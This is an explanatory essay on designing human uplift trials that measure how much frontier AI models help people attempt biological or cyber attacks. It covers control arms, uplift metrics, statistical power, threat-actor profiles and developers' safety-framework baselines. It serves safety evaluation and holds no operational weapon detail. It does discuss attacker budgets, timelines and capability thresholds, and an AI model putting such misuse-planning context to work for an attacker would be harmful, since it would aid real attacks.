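# Multi-Arm Human Uplift Trials: Matching Comparison Groups to Threat Actors' Resources

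## What does an uplift experiment compare?

A human uplift study is an experiment that measures how access to an AI model changes what people can do. Researchers give all participants the same task, let only some of them use the model, and compare the groups' results. Economists use the method to study work, and education researchers use it to study learning. AI safety researchers use it mainly to estimate whether a model would help someone do serious harm, for instance with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. AI developers and governments now run or pay for such studies. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 experts about 16 uplift studies. Seven dealt with misuse by an attacker, and the median study had 110 participants.

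### Why test people as well as the model

Putting questions to a model directly costs less than running an uplift experiment. A benchmark is a fixed set of such questions with a scoring rule. As long as models scored below human experts on biology benchmarks, a developer could argue that they posed little danger. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, points out that this argument no longer holds, because by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But a high score doesn't establish that a model is dangerous, because someone who wants to misuse it has to know what to ask, tell a good answer from a bad one, and then act on it.

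People using a model can do much worse than the model does alone. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology problems to novices with and without AI models. The novices with models did far better than those without, but the models alone often beat the people using them. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a starker example. Beam answered 52% of the questions on a virology test correctly, against 21.1% for human experts. But when ten people without a science background had five hours with Beam for a written planning task in biology, nine scored zero. Beam also refuses many hazardous requests, which may explain some of the zeros. Benchmarks can also understate what a person can do with a model, because a person can question it for hours and check its answers against another model's, which a single-question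 test doesn't measure.

A trial with people measures both the model's capability and the participants' skill in using it. One METR researcher helped run a large laboratory trial in 2025. METR reports that 40% of the trial's participants never uploaded an image to the models, although images might have helped them work out why an experiment had failed. More practised users might have got more help from the same models. The trial cost $1.9 million and took eight weeks, during which developers released four new frontier models. METR therefore proposes using benchmarks for each new release and running trials perhaps twice a year to check how well benchmark scores predict results with people.

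### Arms, access levels and random assignment

An arm is one of the groups in a trial, and the arms differ in what their participants may use. Participants in the AI arm can use the model being tested, usually in addition to the internet. Researchers compare the AI arm with a control arm, whose participants don't have access to that model.

Most trials have two arms. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the two-arm laboratory trial that METR discusses. Of 153 novices, 76 could use Google, Wikipedia, YouTube and similar sites, with AI models blocked. The other 77 could use the same sites plus current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Both groups had the internet, so they differed only in their access to AI models. If the AI group had lost web access, the comparison would have mixed the effect of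 gaining AI models with the effect of losing the internet.

A control arm may have more or less access to information than ordinary web search provides. Four levels of access cover most of the possibilities. Participants in a closed-book arm may use only what they already know. An internet-only arm adds ordinary web search but no AI assistant. A literature arm has the internet plus specialist sources such as paywalled journals and textbooks, and the fourth level is the AI arm. A trial with more than one control arm can begin to distinguish the benefit of information from the benefit of AI help.

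How researchers assign participants to arms matters as much as what the arms contain. If participants could choose, keen and technically confident people might favor the AI arm, and they might have done better even without the model. With random assignment, talent, motivation, prior knowledge and even traits that nobody thought to measure differ between the arms only by chance, and these differences tend to be smaller in larger groups. Nobody can observe the same person doing the same task for the first time both with and without the model, so researchers use the control arm to estimate how people in the AI arm would have done without it, which they call the counterfactual.

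Random assignment determines who has access to the AI, so the trial measures the effect of access rather than use. Some people in the AI arm may barely use the model, and some in the control arm may use AI despite being assigned not to. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, four of the 76 internet-only participants admitted to occasional AI use, and excluding them did not change any conclusion. Some studies do not assign everyone at random. Zhang and colleagues had ten of their 57 participants alternate between working with and without AI in a fixed order. This compares people with themselves, which controls for differences in ability, but it does not control for anything else that changes in the same order.

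### Points and ratios

Uplift is the average result in the AI arm minus the average result in a stated control arm:

uplift = average with AI − average in the control arm

When each participant either succeeds or fails, the average is the success rate, and the uplift is measured in percentage points. Any such difference between two stated arms is called a contrast, and it can be negative. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 5.2% of the AI arm completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, against 6.6% of the internet-only arm, an uplift of −1.4 points. Paskov and colleagues call the term "human uplift study" a misnomer because uplift can be negative, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a label on the grounds that "uplift" presupposes an improvement.

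Researchers can also divide one rate by the other. If 2% of people succeed without AI and 6% succeed with it, the uplift is four percentage points, or a tripling, which sounds more alarming. A rise from 50% to 54% is also four points, but the ratio is only 1.08. Someone estimating harm can read the difference in points directly as four more successes in every hundred attempts. The ratio shows how much the model changes people's chances relative to their chances without it, but it doesn't show the starting rate. It also can't be calculated when nobody in the control arm succeeds, because that would mean dividing by zero.

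The starting rate depends on who is trying. The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that state programmes may receive less relative uplift because they are already capable, though even a modest improvement could matter more in a state programme.

A third measure, the odds ratio, causes the most confusion. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that non-experts using AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol compared with a group using the internet alone. The report does not give success rates alongside this figure. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 4.7 times the odds is a smaller change than 4.7 times the success rate. If 10% of the internet group succeeded, then about 34% of the AI group did, or 3.4 times as many. If 40%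 of the internet group succeeded, then about 76% of the AI group did, or 1.9 times as many. Transformer's article *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* nonetheless reported the odds ratio as "almost five times more likely".

### Participants, tasks and outcomes

An uplift estimate depends on who took part in the trial. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran a trial for UK AISI with 157 participants, half of whom had AI access. On the easiest exercise, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among technically trained participants, though the study's estimates generally could not be distinguished from chance. The term "novice" also covers people with different backgrounds. Half of the novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues came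 from biological fields, although few had much laboratory experience, while Reflection AI recruited people with no scientific or technical education.

The choice of task affects what a trial can measure. A written plan does not test whether someone can handle a pipette, so AI help with planning may not carry over to lab work. A task can also be too hard to show uplift. In the study by Aguirre and colleagues, hardly anyone completed the more difficult exercises, with or without AI. When everyone fails, the measured uplift is close to zero even if the model helped with some of the steps.

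An outcome measure is the rule that turns what participants did into a number. It might record whether they finished, how many points an expert gave their plan, or how long they took. The choice of measure can change the finding. Hong and colleagues saw no advantage for AI in completing the core sequence, but when they broke the tasks into 22 smaller steps, 21 of the steps were reached by a larger share of the AI arm than of the comparison arm. Speed needs particular care because only participants who finish have a finishing time. Aguirre and colleagues report that novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, but the finishers in two arms are no longer randomly assigned groups. If AI helps weaker participants finish, the timed group in the AI arm will include people who would not have finished without it.

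### Telling an effect from luck

Even with perfect random assignment, two arms will rarely produce identical results, since one may by chance get a few more of the able participants. A significance test calculates the P value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if access had no effect. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when P is below 0.05.

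In one of the laboratory tasks, growing cells in culture, 68.8% of the AI arm succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet-only arm. This difference of 13.5 points, or a ratio of 1.25, narrowly missed the conventional 0.05 threshold for significance (P = 0.059). When Hong and colleagues counted only those who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the gap widened to about 17 points and P fell to 0.025, below the threshold. The second comparison is weaker evidence than its P value suggests, because people dropped out after assignment and those who stayed may differ between the arms. Neither result would meet the stricter threshold of 0.005 that *Principles and Guidelines* recommends for new claims about AI's effects. But a nonsignificant result doesn't rule out an effect, and 13.5 points could matter a good deal if the difference is real.

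A confidence interval is more informative here. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated trials. Loosely, it is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. For completion of the core sequence, Hong and colleagues give a ratio of 0.79 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data therefore fit anything from a model that cuts people's success to about a quarter to one that multiplies it by about two and a half. This is good evidence against a tenfold increase, but poor evidence on whether the models helped a little. The interval is so wide because only nine of the 153 participants completed the sequence.

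### Uplift over what?

A model's measured uplift depends on the control arm. Suppose people using a model succeed at a task 30% of the time, while people without it succeed 2% of the time from memory, 12% with web search, and 24% with web search and a good library. The model's uplift is then 28, 18 or 6 percentage points, or 15, 2.5 or 1.25 as a ratio. All of these figures are correct, but a developer trying to reassure the public would quote a different one from a campaigner trying to alarm it.

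An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues said of control conditions that "it's always relative to something", and published definitions do not remove the problem. Zhang and colleagues define uplift as doing better than with internet-only resources, which at least fixes the comparison. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting safety tests (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), adopts a definition "relative to status quo tools", with internet search as the example. But the status quo changes. Search engines now build AI into their results, so an ordinary web search in 2026 may already provide some of the AI assistance that the control arm is supposed to lack.

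Reflection AI called its study an uplift trial, although no participant worked without AI. The trial compared ten people using Beam with ten using another AI model, Kimi K3. The Beam group averaged 0.4 points and the Kimi group 6.6, so Beam's uplift over Kimi K3 was −6.2 points. This helps assess whether releasing Beam adds to the danger from models already available, but doesn't measure what either model adds to a web search. Reflection AI nevertheless concluded that neither model gives novices material help. Beam's low scores give some support to this conclusion about Beam, since no one can score below zero and a group averaging 0.4 cannot have gained more than 0.4 points over any control arm. The support is weak for Kimi K3 because one of its ten users scored 56, and one in ten is compatible with a true rate of such scores anywhere from under 1% to over 40%.

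An uplift ratio can obscure what was compared. A table in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists 2.53 times for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in the same column as the 4.16 times that Zhang and colleagues found for accuracy on their biology problems. The first ratio comes from a developer's trial of weapons planning and the second largely from test questions, so the higher ratio does not mean that the model is more dangerous. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against comparing such estimates directly.

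*Principles and Guidelines* suggests wording that would prevent most of this. Researchers should be able to state the study's population and task, the AI access they assigned, the size of the change with its confidence interval, and what they compared that access with. Uplift has no defined size without the last item, which is the hardest to supply because it depends on the threat actor, the person or group whose misuse the study models. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a small pilot trial, argues that the definition of uplift should follow from an explicit model of the risk, including the resources the threat actor would have without AI.

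## What do several levels of access show that a single control arm hides?

A trial with one control arm makes only one comparison, which in misuse studies is often between an AI arm and an internet-only arm. Researchers need more arms to learn whether a good library would have closed the gap between the two, or whether outside help of any kind makes a difference on the task.

### Splitting the total gain

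A hypothetical trial has four arms and a task scored out of 100. Each arm after the first has the previous arm's resources plus one more, so people in the AI arm have the internet, the specialist literature and the model.

| Arm | Average score | Gain over the arm above | AI arm's lead over this arm | AI arm's score as a multiple of this arm's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 10 | – | 44 | 5.4 |
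| Internet-only | 30 | 20 | 24 | 1.8 |
| Literature | 36 | 6 | 18 | 1.5 |
| AI | 54 | 18 | – | – |

The whole climb from closed-book to AI is 44 points, and it splits into the internet's gain, the literature's further gain and the AI's further gain:

54 − 10 = (30 − 10) + (36 − 30) + (54 − 36) = 20 + 6 + 18

The scores of the two middle arms cancel out, so the steps always add up to the total. Ratios work the same way, except that they multiply (3 × 1.2 × 1.5 = 5.4).

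With a closed-book control, the AI arm's lead would therefore include 20 points from web search and 6 from journals and textbooks. With an internet-only control, it would still include the 6 points. The model itself adds 18 points for someone who already has these sources.

A single contrast can also give the same result in very different situations. Suppose the internet-only and literature arms had averaged 50 and 52. The AI arm would still have led the closed-book arm by 44 points, but the model would have added only 2 points to what a person with a library could already do. If those arms had averaged 11 and 12, the model would have added 42 points. From the closed-book contrast alone, a reader could not tell whether the model was nearly redundant or accounted for almost all of the gain.

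The cancelling that makes the split exact also makes it vulnerable to chance differences between arms. Each middle arm's average counts towards the step below it and against the step above, so bad luck in one arm moves points from one resource to another. If the internet-only arm got several weak participants and averaged 26 instead of 30, the internet's gain would shrink to 16 and the literature's would grow to 10. The total would still be 44, so checking the arithmetic would not reveal the error. The literature step is the most vulnerable because it is the smallest.

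The model supplies 18 of the 44 points, or 41%, but treating that percentage as its share of the help also assumes that a point represents the same amount of help anywhere on the scale. If the first 30 points reward facts that anyone can look up and later points reward judgement, the model's 18 points may represent more help than the internet's 20.

### Nested arms and rival arms

Arms are nested when each one keeps the resources of the arm before it and adds another. The sum above depends on this nesting. The equivalent in drug research is the add-on study, in which all patients receive the standard treatment and some also receive the new drug. The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), the US drug regulator's edition of an international guideline, describes two limits of add-on studies that also apply to uplift trials. Add-on studies are useful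 only when the standard treatment leaves room for improvement. They also show only the benefit of the combination, and the new drug might perform differently by itself. In an uplift trial, a model can't add much on a task where web search already brings people close to full marks. A gain over the internet-only arm also doesn't show how well people would do with the model and no browser.

In practice, two arms may differ by more than the added resource. Hong and colleagues used nested arms, but people in their AI arm also received training in how to use the models, so the contrast measures the combined effect of access and training.

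In some trials, each arm has something the other lacks. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared students who had ChatGPT and no search engine with students who had Google, with its AI features disabled, and no ChatGPT. The ChatGPT group performed better and retained less. This result shows the effect of swapping a search engine for a chatbot. Students with both might have done better than either group, or might have ignored the search engine, and a trial with these two arms can't show which.

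A nested trial can turn into a rival one by accident. Suppose that in the invented trial the researchers give the AI arm the internet and the model but forget the journal subscriptions, and the arm averages 50. Its lead over the literature arm is then:

50 − 36 = (50 − 30) − (36 − 30) = 20 − 6 = 14

This contrast is the model's gain over the internet minus the library's gain over the internet. It measures whether AI can replace a library, but readers can mistake it for the amount AI adds to one. If both arms had averaged 36, the model would be as useful as a library, which could matter a great deal to someone who can't get into one. But the contrast would be zero, and a careless reader would call the model useless.

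Comparisons between rival arms can be unfair in ways that nested arms mostly avoid. The FDA guideline warns that a drug may look weaker because its dose was too low, and that the timing of measurements can favour one treatment. For example, researchers comparing two painkillers favour the faster-acting one if they give heavy weight to early pain. A library probably helps slowly, because people need hours to find the right papers and more hours to understand them, while a chatbot answers in seconds. A two-hour trial would therefore favour the chatbot, but a two-month trial of the same task might not.

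### When AI and the internet overlap

In a nested trial, the researchers decide the order in which resources arrive. They add the internet first and AI last, so they never see what AI does for people who lack the internet. A factorial design fills in the missing combination by crossing the two factors, internet yes or no and AI yes or no. Here are the average scores from another invented trial:

| | No AI | AI |
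|---|---|---|
| No internet | 10 | 48 |
| Internet | 30 | 54 |

AI adds 38 points for people without the internet and 24 for people with it. The difference between those two effects is the interaction:

(54 − 30) − (48 − 10) = 24 − 38 = −14

The internet adds 20 points without AI and only 6 with it, which is also a difference of −14. If neither resource affected the value of the other, people with both would average 10 + 20 + 38 = 68. They average 54, which is 14 points lower.

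A negative interaction most likely arises because the model and the web supply many of the same facts, and finding a fact a second time doesn't help. A limit in the task can produce the same pattern. If hardly anyone can score above 55, however much help they get, two good resources will seem to overlap even when they help in different ways. The interaction could also be positive, because people with web access might catch the model's mistakes. The two resources together would then raise scores by more than the sum of their separate effects.

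Drugs don't always overlap like this. The FDA guideline cites a factorial trial in which aspirin and streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots, each independently reduced deaths after heart attacks, and their effects added up. There seems to be less reason to expect the effects of two sources of information to add up.

The interaction also means that the AI's share of the total gain depends on which resource is counted first. Having both resources rather than neither adds 44 points. Counting the internet first attributes 20 of those points to the internet and 24 to AI, while counting AI first attributes 38 to AI and 6 to the internet. Both splits are correct because either resource could have supplied 14 of the points. For estimating misuse, the relevant figure for AI is 24, with the internet counted first, because people had the internet long before they had chatbots and nearly everyone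 who could get hold of an AI model can also search the web.

Analysts of factorial trials often report an average effect, which for AI would be (38 + 24) / 2 = 31 points. With an interaction this large, 31 is the right figure for neither group. The trial supports two separate claims instead, a gain of 38 points compared with having nothing and a gain of 24 compared with having the internet. (Factorial designs can also save participants, but a strong interaction makes the saving harder to realise.)

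### What "AI help" still bundles together

Even the last step of the four-arm trial, the 18-point difference between the literature arm and the AI arm, is the combined effect of several kinds of help. A model finds relevant passages faster than a person can, combines scattered sources into a single account, explains unfamiliar ideas at the reader's level, suggests why an attempt failed and comments on drafts.

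The mixture matters for predicting harm. If the 18 points came mostly from faster retrieval, a patient person with a library could eventually do without the model. If they came from troubleshooting, more time in the library might not help much, since a textbook can't provide feedback on a person's particular mistake.

More arms could test some of these separately. To test for speed, researchers could give a second literature arm twice as long. If it caught up with the AI arm, the model was mainly saving time. To test for synthesis, they could give participants a well-written summary of the literature but no way to ask questions about it. Any lead the AI arm still had would then come from being able to converse with the model. To test for feedback, they could have participants work from the literature alone until they had a draft, then use the model only for comments on it. An assistant that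 explained general concepts but never saw a participant's work would come close to testing explanation alone.

None of these arms would isolate its component perfectly, because good feedback usually contains some explanation, and a summary saves time as well as combining sources. A clear summary of dangerous material would itself be dangerous, so researchers would do better to try the summary arm on a harmless task that requires similar skills.

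Education researchers have already run trials that vary the kind of AI help people receive. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) describes an online experiment in which people practised fraction arithmetic and then took a test without assistance. They were randomly assigned to practise under one of five conditions: no AI, an AI assistant alone, the assistant plus feedback designed to make them think about their own learning, the assistant plus a reward, or the assistant plus both. The four AI groups form a two-by-two factorial design, with or without feedback and with or without a reward, and the no-AI group is a separate control. Researchers can therefore estimate the effect of the feedback, and whether the reward changes it, separately from the effect of the assistant. The feedback reduced how much people left to the assistant, which a comparison of AI with no AI could not have revealed.

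*Beyond Access* (2026) separated access from guidance in an undergraduate statistics course. Of 50 students, 17 practised without a model, 17 used one freely, and 16 used the same model on the same platform after training and with rules about using it to learn. Comparing the guided and unrestricted groups measures the effect of the training and rules, which Hong and colleagues' contrast combines with the effect of access. The evidence is weaker than a randomized trial's because the course staff or researchers balanced the groups by hand, using early practice and quiz scores.

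Both studies tested people without the model, because a teacher wants to know what students have learned. A misuse study generally has to let participants use the model during the test, since an attacker can keep using it. The studies' designs therefore apply to misuse research more readily than their results do.

Reading participants' chat logs is cheaper than adding arms, and *Principles and Guidelines* encourages researchers to collect data on how AI outputs change what people do. Logs can show that successful participants asked for troubleshooting help more often, but not that the help caused their success, because participants chose what to ask. Those who asked for it may have done so because they had got far enough for something to go wrong. The logs are most useful for deciding which component to test in its own arm in the next trial.

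### Reading a null result

If the AI arm does no better than the internet-only arm, the model may not help, or it may help and the trial could not have detected it.

Drug researchers call the ability to detect such a difference assay sensitivity, which the FDA guideline defines as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. Finding a difference shows that a trial had assay sensitivity, but a trial that finds none generally contains no direct evidence either way. The guideline lists depression, anxiety and seasonal allergies among the conditions where this is a familiar problem, because drugs known to be effective don't reliably beat a placebo even in well-run trials.

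The guideline's remedy is a three-arm trial that compares the new drug, a placebo and an established drug. If the established drug beats the placebo and the new drug doesn't, the trial could detect a working drug, and the new drug probably either doesn't work or is weaker than the established one. If neither drug beats the placebo, the trial probably couldn't detect a working drug, so the result is little evidence against the new one.

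In an uplift trial, a closed-book arm helps check whether information affects performance on the task at all. Anyone in a position to misuse an AI model can also use a search engine, so the 44-point lead in the first example is a poor estimate of danger.

In three hypothetical trials, AI adds at most one point to the average score with web search alone. In the first, the closed-book arm averages 10, the internet-only arm 30 and the AI arm 31. Information raised scores by 20 points, so help can improve performance on this task, and the one-point gain is meaningful evidence that the model added little. In the second, the averages are 4, 5 and 5. Perhaps the task was too hard, or depended on manual skill, or nobody tried. In any of these cases, the trial gives little evidence about the model's usefulness on other tasks. In the third, the averages are 88, 90 and 91, because the participants knew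 nearly everything before they started. Without the closed-book arm, the researchers could still see that scores were very low or very high, but not whether information had affected them.

This check is limited because closed-book participants know they have nothing, whereas patients given a placebo don't know what they are getting. The closed-book arm is therefore more like what the guideline calls a no-treatment control, which under the guideline is suitable only when the outcomes are objective and people's expectations are unlikely to influence them. Some closed-book participants may give up after ten minutes, in which case part of the 20-point gap would reflect differences in effort. McCaslin and colleagues point out that incentives can dramatically affect performance in uplift tasks, so it would help to pay for good results in every arm. Using graders who don't know which arm the work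 came from would remove a different source of bias.

A more serious limit is that the closed-book arm tests the wrong part of the scale. A rise from 10 to 30 shows that help can improve scores within that range, but not that anyone could have scored 40. In the drug trial, the new drug and the established drug are both compared with the same placebo. Most uplift trials compare AI with the internet, so the closer equivalent of an established drug would be an arm with both the internet and a human expert. If expert coaching raised the average to 50 while the model raised it to 31, the model's small effect couldn't be explained by a lack of room for improvement on the task. Such an arm would be costly, and for a hazardous task it might be unwise.

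The closed-book arm can give false reassurance about a trial's sensitivity. The guideline warns that a drug trial loses sensitivity when patients take something else that interferes with the comparison. Secret AI use in the internet-only arm has the same effect, because it would raise that arm's score and shrink the AI arm's lead. It would also widen the gap between the internet-only and closed-book arms, which would make the trial look more sensitive even though it had become less so.

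### An experiment with no tools, search and a chatbot

Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) compared three levels of access in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a widely reported experiment on the mental downsides of using AI, not on misuse. They had 54 people write essays, 18 with ChatGPT, 18 with a search engine and 18 with no tools. Each person kept the same condition for three sessions while scalp electrodes recorded brain activity. The researchers interviewed participants after each session, and human teachers and an AI judge scored the essays. In a fourth session, 18 people returned and switched conditions. Those who had used ChatGPT wrote without tools, and those who had written without tools used ChatGPT. The sessions were spread over four months.

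Participants in the ChatGPT and search groups could use only their assigned tool, so comparing the two groups shows the effect of replacing a search engine with a chatbot.

The main brain measure was connectivity, or how strongly the signals at different electrodes were related. It was strongest in the group without tools, intermediate in the search group and weakest in the ChatGPT group. Kosmyna and colleagues concluded that cognitive activity "scaled down in relation to external tool use." Participants' sense that the essays were their own followed the same order. The ChatGPT users had trouble quoting from essays they had written minutes earlier.

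The quoting result shows why a middle group is useful. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* that the ChatGPT group did significantly worse than both other groups, while the search group and the group without tools did not differ (P = 1, the highest value possible). With only the ChatGPT group and the group without tools, a reader could have blamed outside help in general. But the search group also had outside help and could still quote its essays, so the problem seems specific to the chatbot. This fits badly with the idea that performance declines steadily as people get more help.

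Stanković and colleagues slightly overstate their finding by calling it a null effect for search. The ChatGPT result shows that the quoting test could detect a large difference, but with 18 people in each group it could easily have missed a moderate one.

Stanković and colleagues' main objection to the study as a whole is its sample size. They calculate that a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect would require about 159 participants. Even the more usual 80% chance would require roughly 100, nearly twice the number who took part. Some results for particular essay topics are based on only two to four essays per group. The brain analysis involved up to 1,000 separate statistical tests, which are bound to produce false positives, and Stanković and colleagues could not establish how thoroughly the researchers had corrected for them. They also found exceptions to the overall ordering of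 the groups. In some frequency bands, the ChatGPT group had stronger connectivity than the search group.

The fourth session had no control arm that repeated a prompt with the same tool as before. Participants wrote on prompts they had already seen, and those who switched to ChatGPT remembered more of their essays. This improvement could have come from the new tool or from having thought about the topic before. The missing arm would have shown how much was due to practice.

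## Which control arms fit which threat actor?

Researchers who study misuse have less choice of conditions than Kosmyna and colleagues, who could use whichever ones would help them learn the most about essay writing. Misuse researchers want to know how much more harm a particular kind of person could do with the model, and that person already has some resources. So the control arm should get the resources the threat actor would have without the model, and the AI arm should get the same resources plus the model.

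Write R for the actor's resources, M for the model, and Y( ) for the average score people reach with whatever stands in the brackets. The uplift for this actor is then:

uplift = Y(R + M) − Y(R)

Suppose a threat actor can read paywalled journals. If researchers give journals to the AI arm but not to the control arm, they overestimate the uplift by however much journals help without AI. If they withhold journals from both arms, they measure a real uplift, but for an actor with fewer resources. That figure will probably be too high if the model can substitute for the journals, and too low if people need the journals to check the model's answers. If the control arm has resources the actor lacks, the model will look less useful than it would be to that actor.

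### Describing the actor

Researchers can't fill in R without a description of the actor. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes a standard form for this description. (This is James Zhang, who wrote the paper as a master's project at Tsinghua University, not the Zhang who led the biology trial with novices.) The form has six attributes, each with four or five tiers.

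| Attribute | Lowest tier | A middle tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (skill with AI) | Types prompts into existing apps | Builds workflows around models | Extends what the field thinks possible |
| Prior domain knowledge | None that is relevant | Some specific expertise, can plan an approach | Intuitive mastery |
| Organisational capacity | One to four people who do everything | 12 to 30 people with defined roles | An institution of 100 or more |
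| Operational infrastructure | Public resources only | Restricted resources, through an institution | Large, lasting facilities |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | $50,000 to $1 million | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon | Under a day | A week to a month | Over six months |

Zhang treats the attributes separately because actors are often strong in some and weak in others. A small extremist cell may have deep knowledge and plenty of time but almost no money, so "moderately capable" would describe it badly.

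The money and time tiers are based on records of past attacks. Of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe, nearly all cost less than $50,000. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, spent about $69 million in today's money on its chemical weapons programme. Of 272 American terrorism cases with usable dates, about half took more than three months to plan, whereas Reflection AI gave its participants five hours. Zhang treats the highest money tier as provisional because so few cases reach it.

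The form is hard to fill in correctly. In one of Zhang's worked examples, a graduate researcher has hardly used AI beyond ordinary consumer apps. That matches the lowest tier of technical sophistication, but Zhang assigns the researcher to the next tier up, which is for people who run their own models. In the other example, a criminal group rents its infrastructure, but Zhang assigns it to the tier for actors who own theirs. If the scheme's designer can misplace an actor, two laboratories will sometimes code the same actor differently. I expect the form to work better as a checklist of things to specify than as a measuring scale.

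AI developers' safety policies vary in how much detail they give about threat actors. Zhang collected every description of someone who might misuse AI for cyberattacks or for CBRN weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) from the published policies of twelve developers, as they stood in April 2026. Magic described someone with a talented computer science undergraduate's skills, three months and $1 million of computing power. Microsoft defined its labels by education, so an expert has a PhD in a related field. For cyberattacks, Amazon described a moderately skilled actor, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of the field, but for CBRN weapons it wrote only of "a non-subject matter expert". Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no threat actor.

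None of the descriptions that Zhang collected mentions whether the actor can read paywalled journals, so a researcher can't tell from these policies whether an internet-only arm or a literature arm is the right control.

Similar descriptions of threat actors can also cover different people. Anthropic's policy concerns people with "basic technical backgrounds" and gives undergraduate science and engineering degrees as an example. The Amazon-led study *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* also set out to test people with a little technical education, but for its biological scenario it accepted only those who had passed at least one relevant college course and had not completed a degree in the field. Someone with a biology degree therefore fits Anthropic's description but could not have taken part in Amazon's biological scenario.

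### Which year is "without the model"?

A description of the actor does not specify what other AI the actor has. Four large developers answer this question differently in their current safety frameworks, which set out the capabilities that call for stronger safeguards. These frameworks are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

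| Framework and threshold | Actor | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" (known biological or chemical threats) | "Novice" with a basic relevant technical background | Unlimited access to the tools available in 2021 |
| Google, CBRN | "Low to medium resourced actors" | No generative AI |
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds | None named |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs | For example, the best AI models of 2023 |
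| Meta, chemical and biological | Various, from low-skill actors to well-resourced, high-skill groups | Textbooks, the internet and existing AI |

(Meta's baseline is as *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* quotes it, and the descriptions of Meta's actors come from Zhang.)

The right control arm depends on which company's baseline the trial uses. Under Google's, the control group would use web search with the AI features switched off. Under OpenAI's, it would have much the same, since ChatGPT only appeared in 2022, but "unlimited access" could easily cover paid journals and specialist software, in which case a literature arm would fit better than an internet-only arm. Under Anthropic's example, the control group would use an AI model from 2023, and under Meta's, it would use whatever models are already out. A new model will usually show less uplift over an old model than over no AI, and even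 less over its current rivals.

Meta's baseline also rises as new models are released. Suppose people score three points higher with each new model than with the one before. After ten releases they have gained 30 points, but each comparison with existing AI has shown only three. A fixed baseline would show all 30. A developer deciding about one release also has reason to ask what that release adds, and Google sensibly considers both questions. It defines uplift against a world without generative AI, and considers what other public models can do later, when it judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Researchers who can afford two control arms, one without generative AI and one with existing models, could measure both.

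Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026. The version Zhang surveyed gave "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" as its example. The new threshold is met if a well-resourced team with the model could do what would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number (perhaps hundreds) of world-leading specialists. Researchers can build a trial around the new threshold because it specifies the help the model would have to replace.

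OpenAI's wording is looser. A critic complains in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the High threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. No trial of ordinary size could determine whether the figure was as low as 0.01%, because even if none of 150 participants succeeded, the true success rate could still be about 2%, or 200 times higher. The framework remains in force, and in 2026 OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out cyber capabilities at the framework's "Critical" level, the one above High.

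### From a profile to a trial

The threat actor's domain knowledge determines whom researchers should recruit, because a briefing can't replace years of practice. Much of what an expert knows is tacit, meaning that people learn it by doing the work and can't easily write it down. As a partial substitute, Zhang suggests giving participants the steps that the actor could already manage, so that participants don't get stuck on obstacles the actor wouldn't face. That might work where a step has a written answer, but it won't give participants the judgement to tell whether an odd result matters.

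Participants in every arm, including the AI arm, need whatever information and infrastructure the threat actor has, such as journals, specialist software or a laboratory. Zhang also proposes that researchers state which tier of infrastructure their test environment represents, because otherwise two trials can differ in this respect without anyone noticing.

Money and time should be equal across arms and close to what the actor has. In Amazon's study, every participant within a scenario planned for the same fictional attacker with the same budget, $7,500 for a lone actor and $75,000 for a nuclear smuggler. Time was harder to match. The first planning session lasted six hours, so Amazon's researchers told the expert graders to remember that a real attacker might have weeks or months, and not to mark a plan down for using bullet points. Graders can allow for missing detail in this way, but they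 can't give credit for ideas that participants would have had with more time.

Giving each arm equal time doesn't remove this problem, because a short trial still favours a quick chatbot over slower sources. But Zhang points out that participants spend the first part of any session getting oriented. People who are still learning to use the model when time runs out will show less uplift than a practised attacker would get. A trial that is too short can therefore overstate or understate uplift.

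How the threat actor is organised determines whether participants work alone or in teams. This choice affects the study's sample size as well as its realism. Each team produces one result, so 60 people in teams of three give only 20 results.

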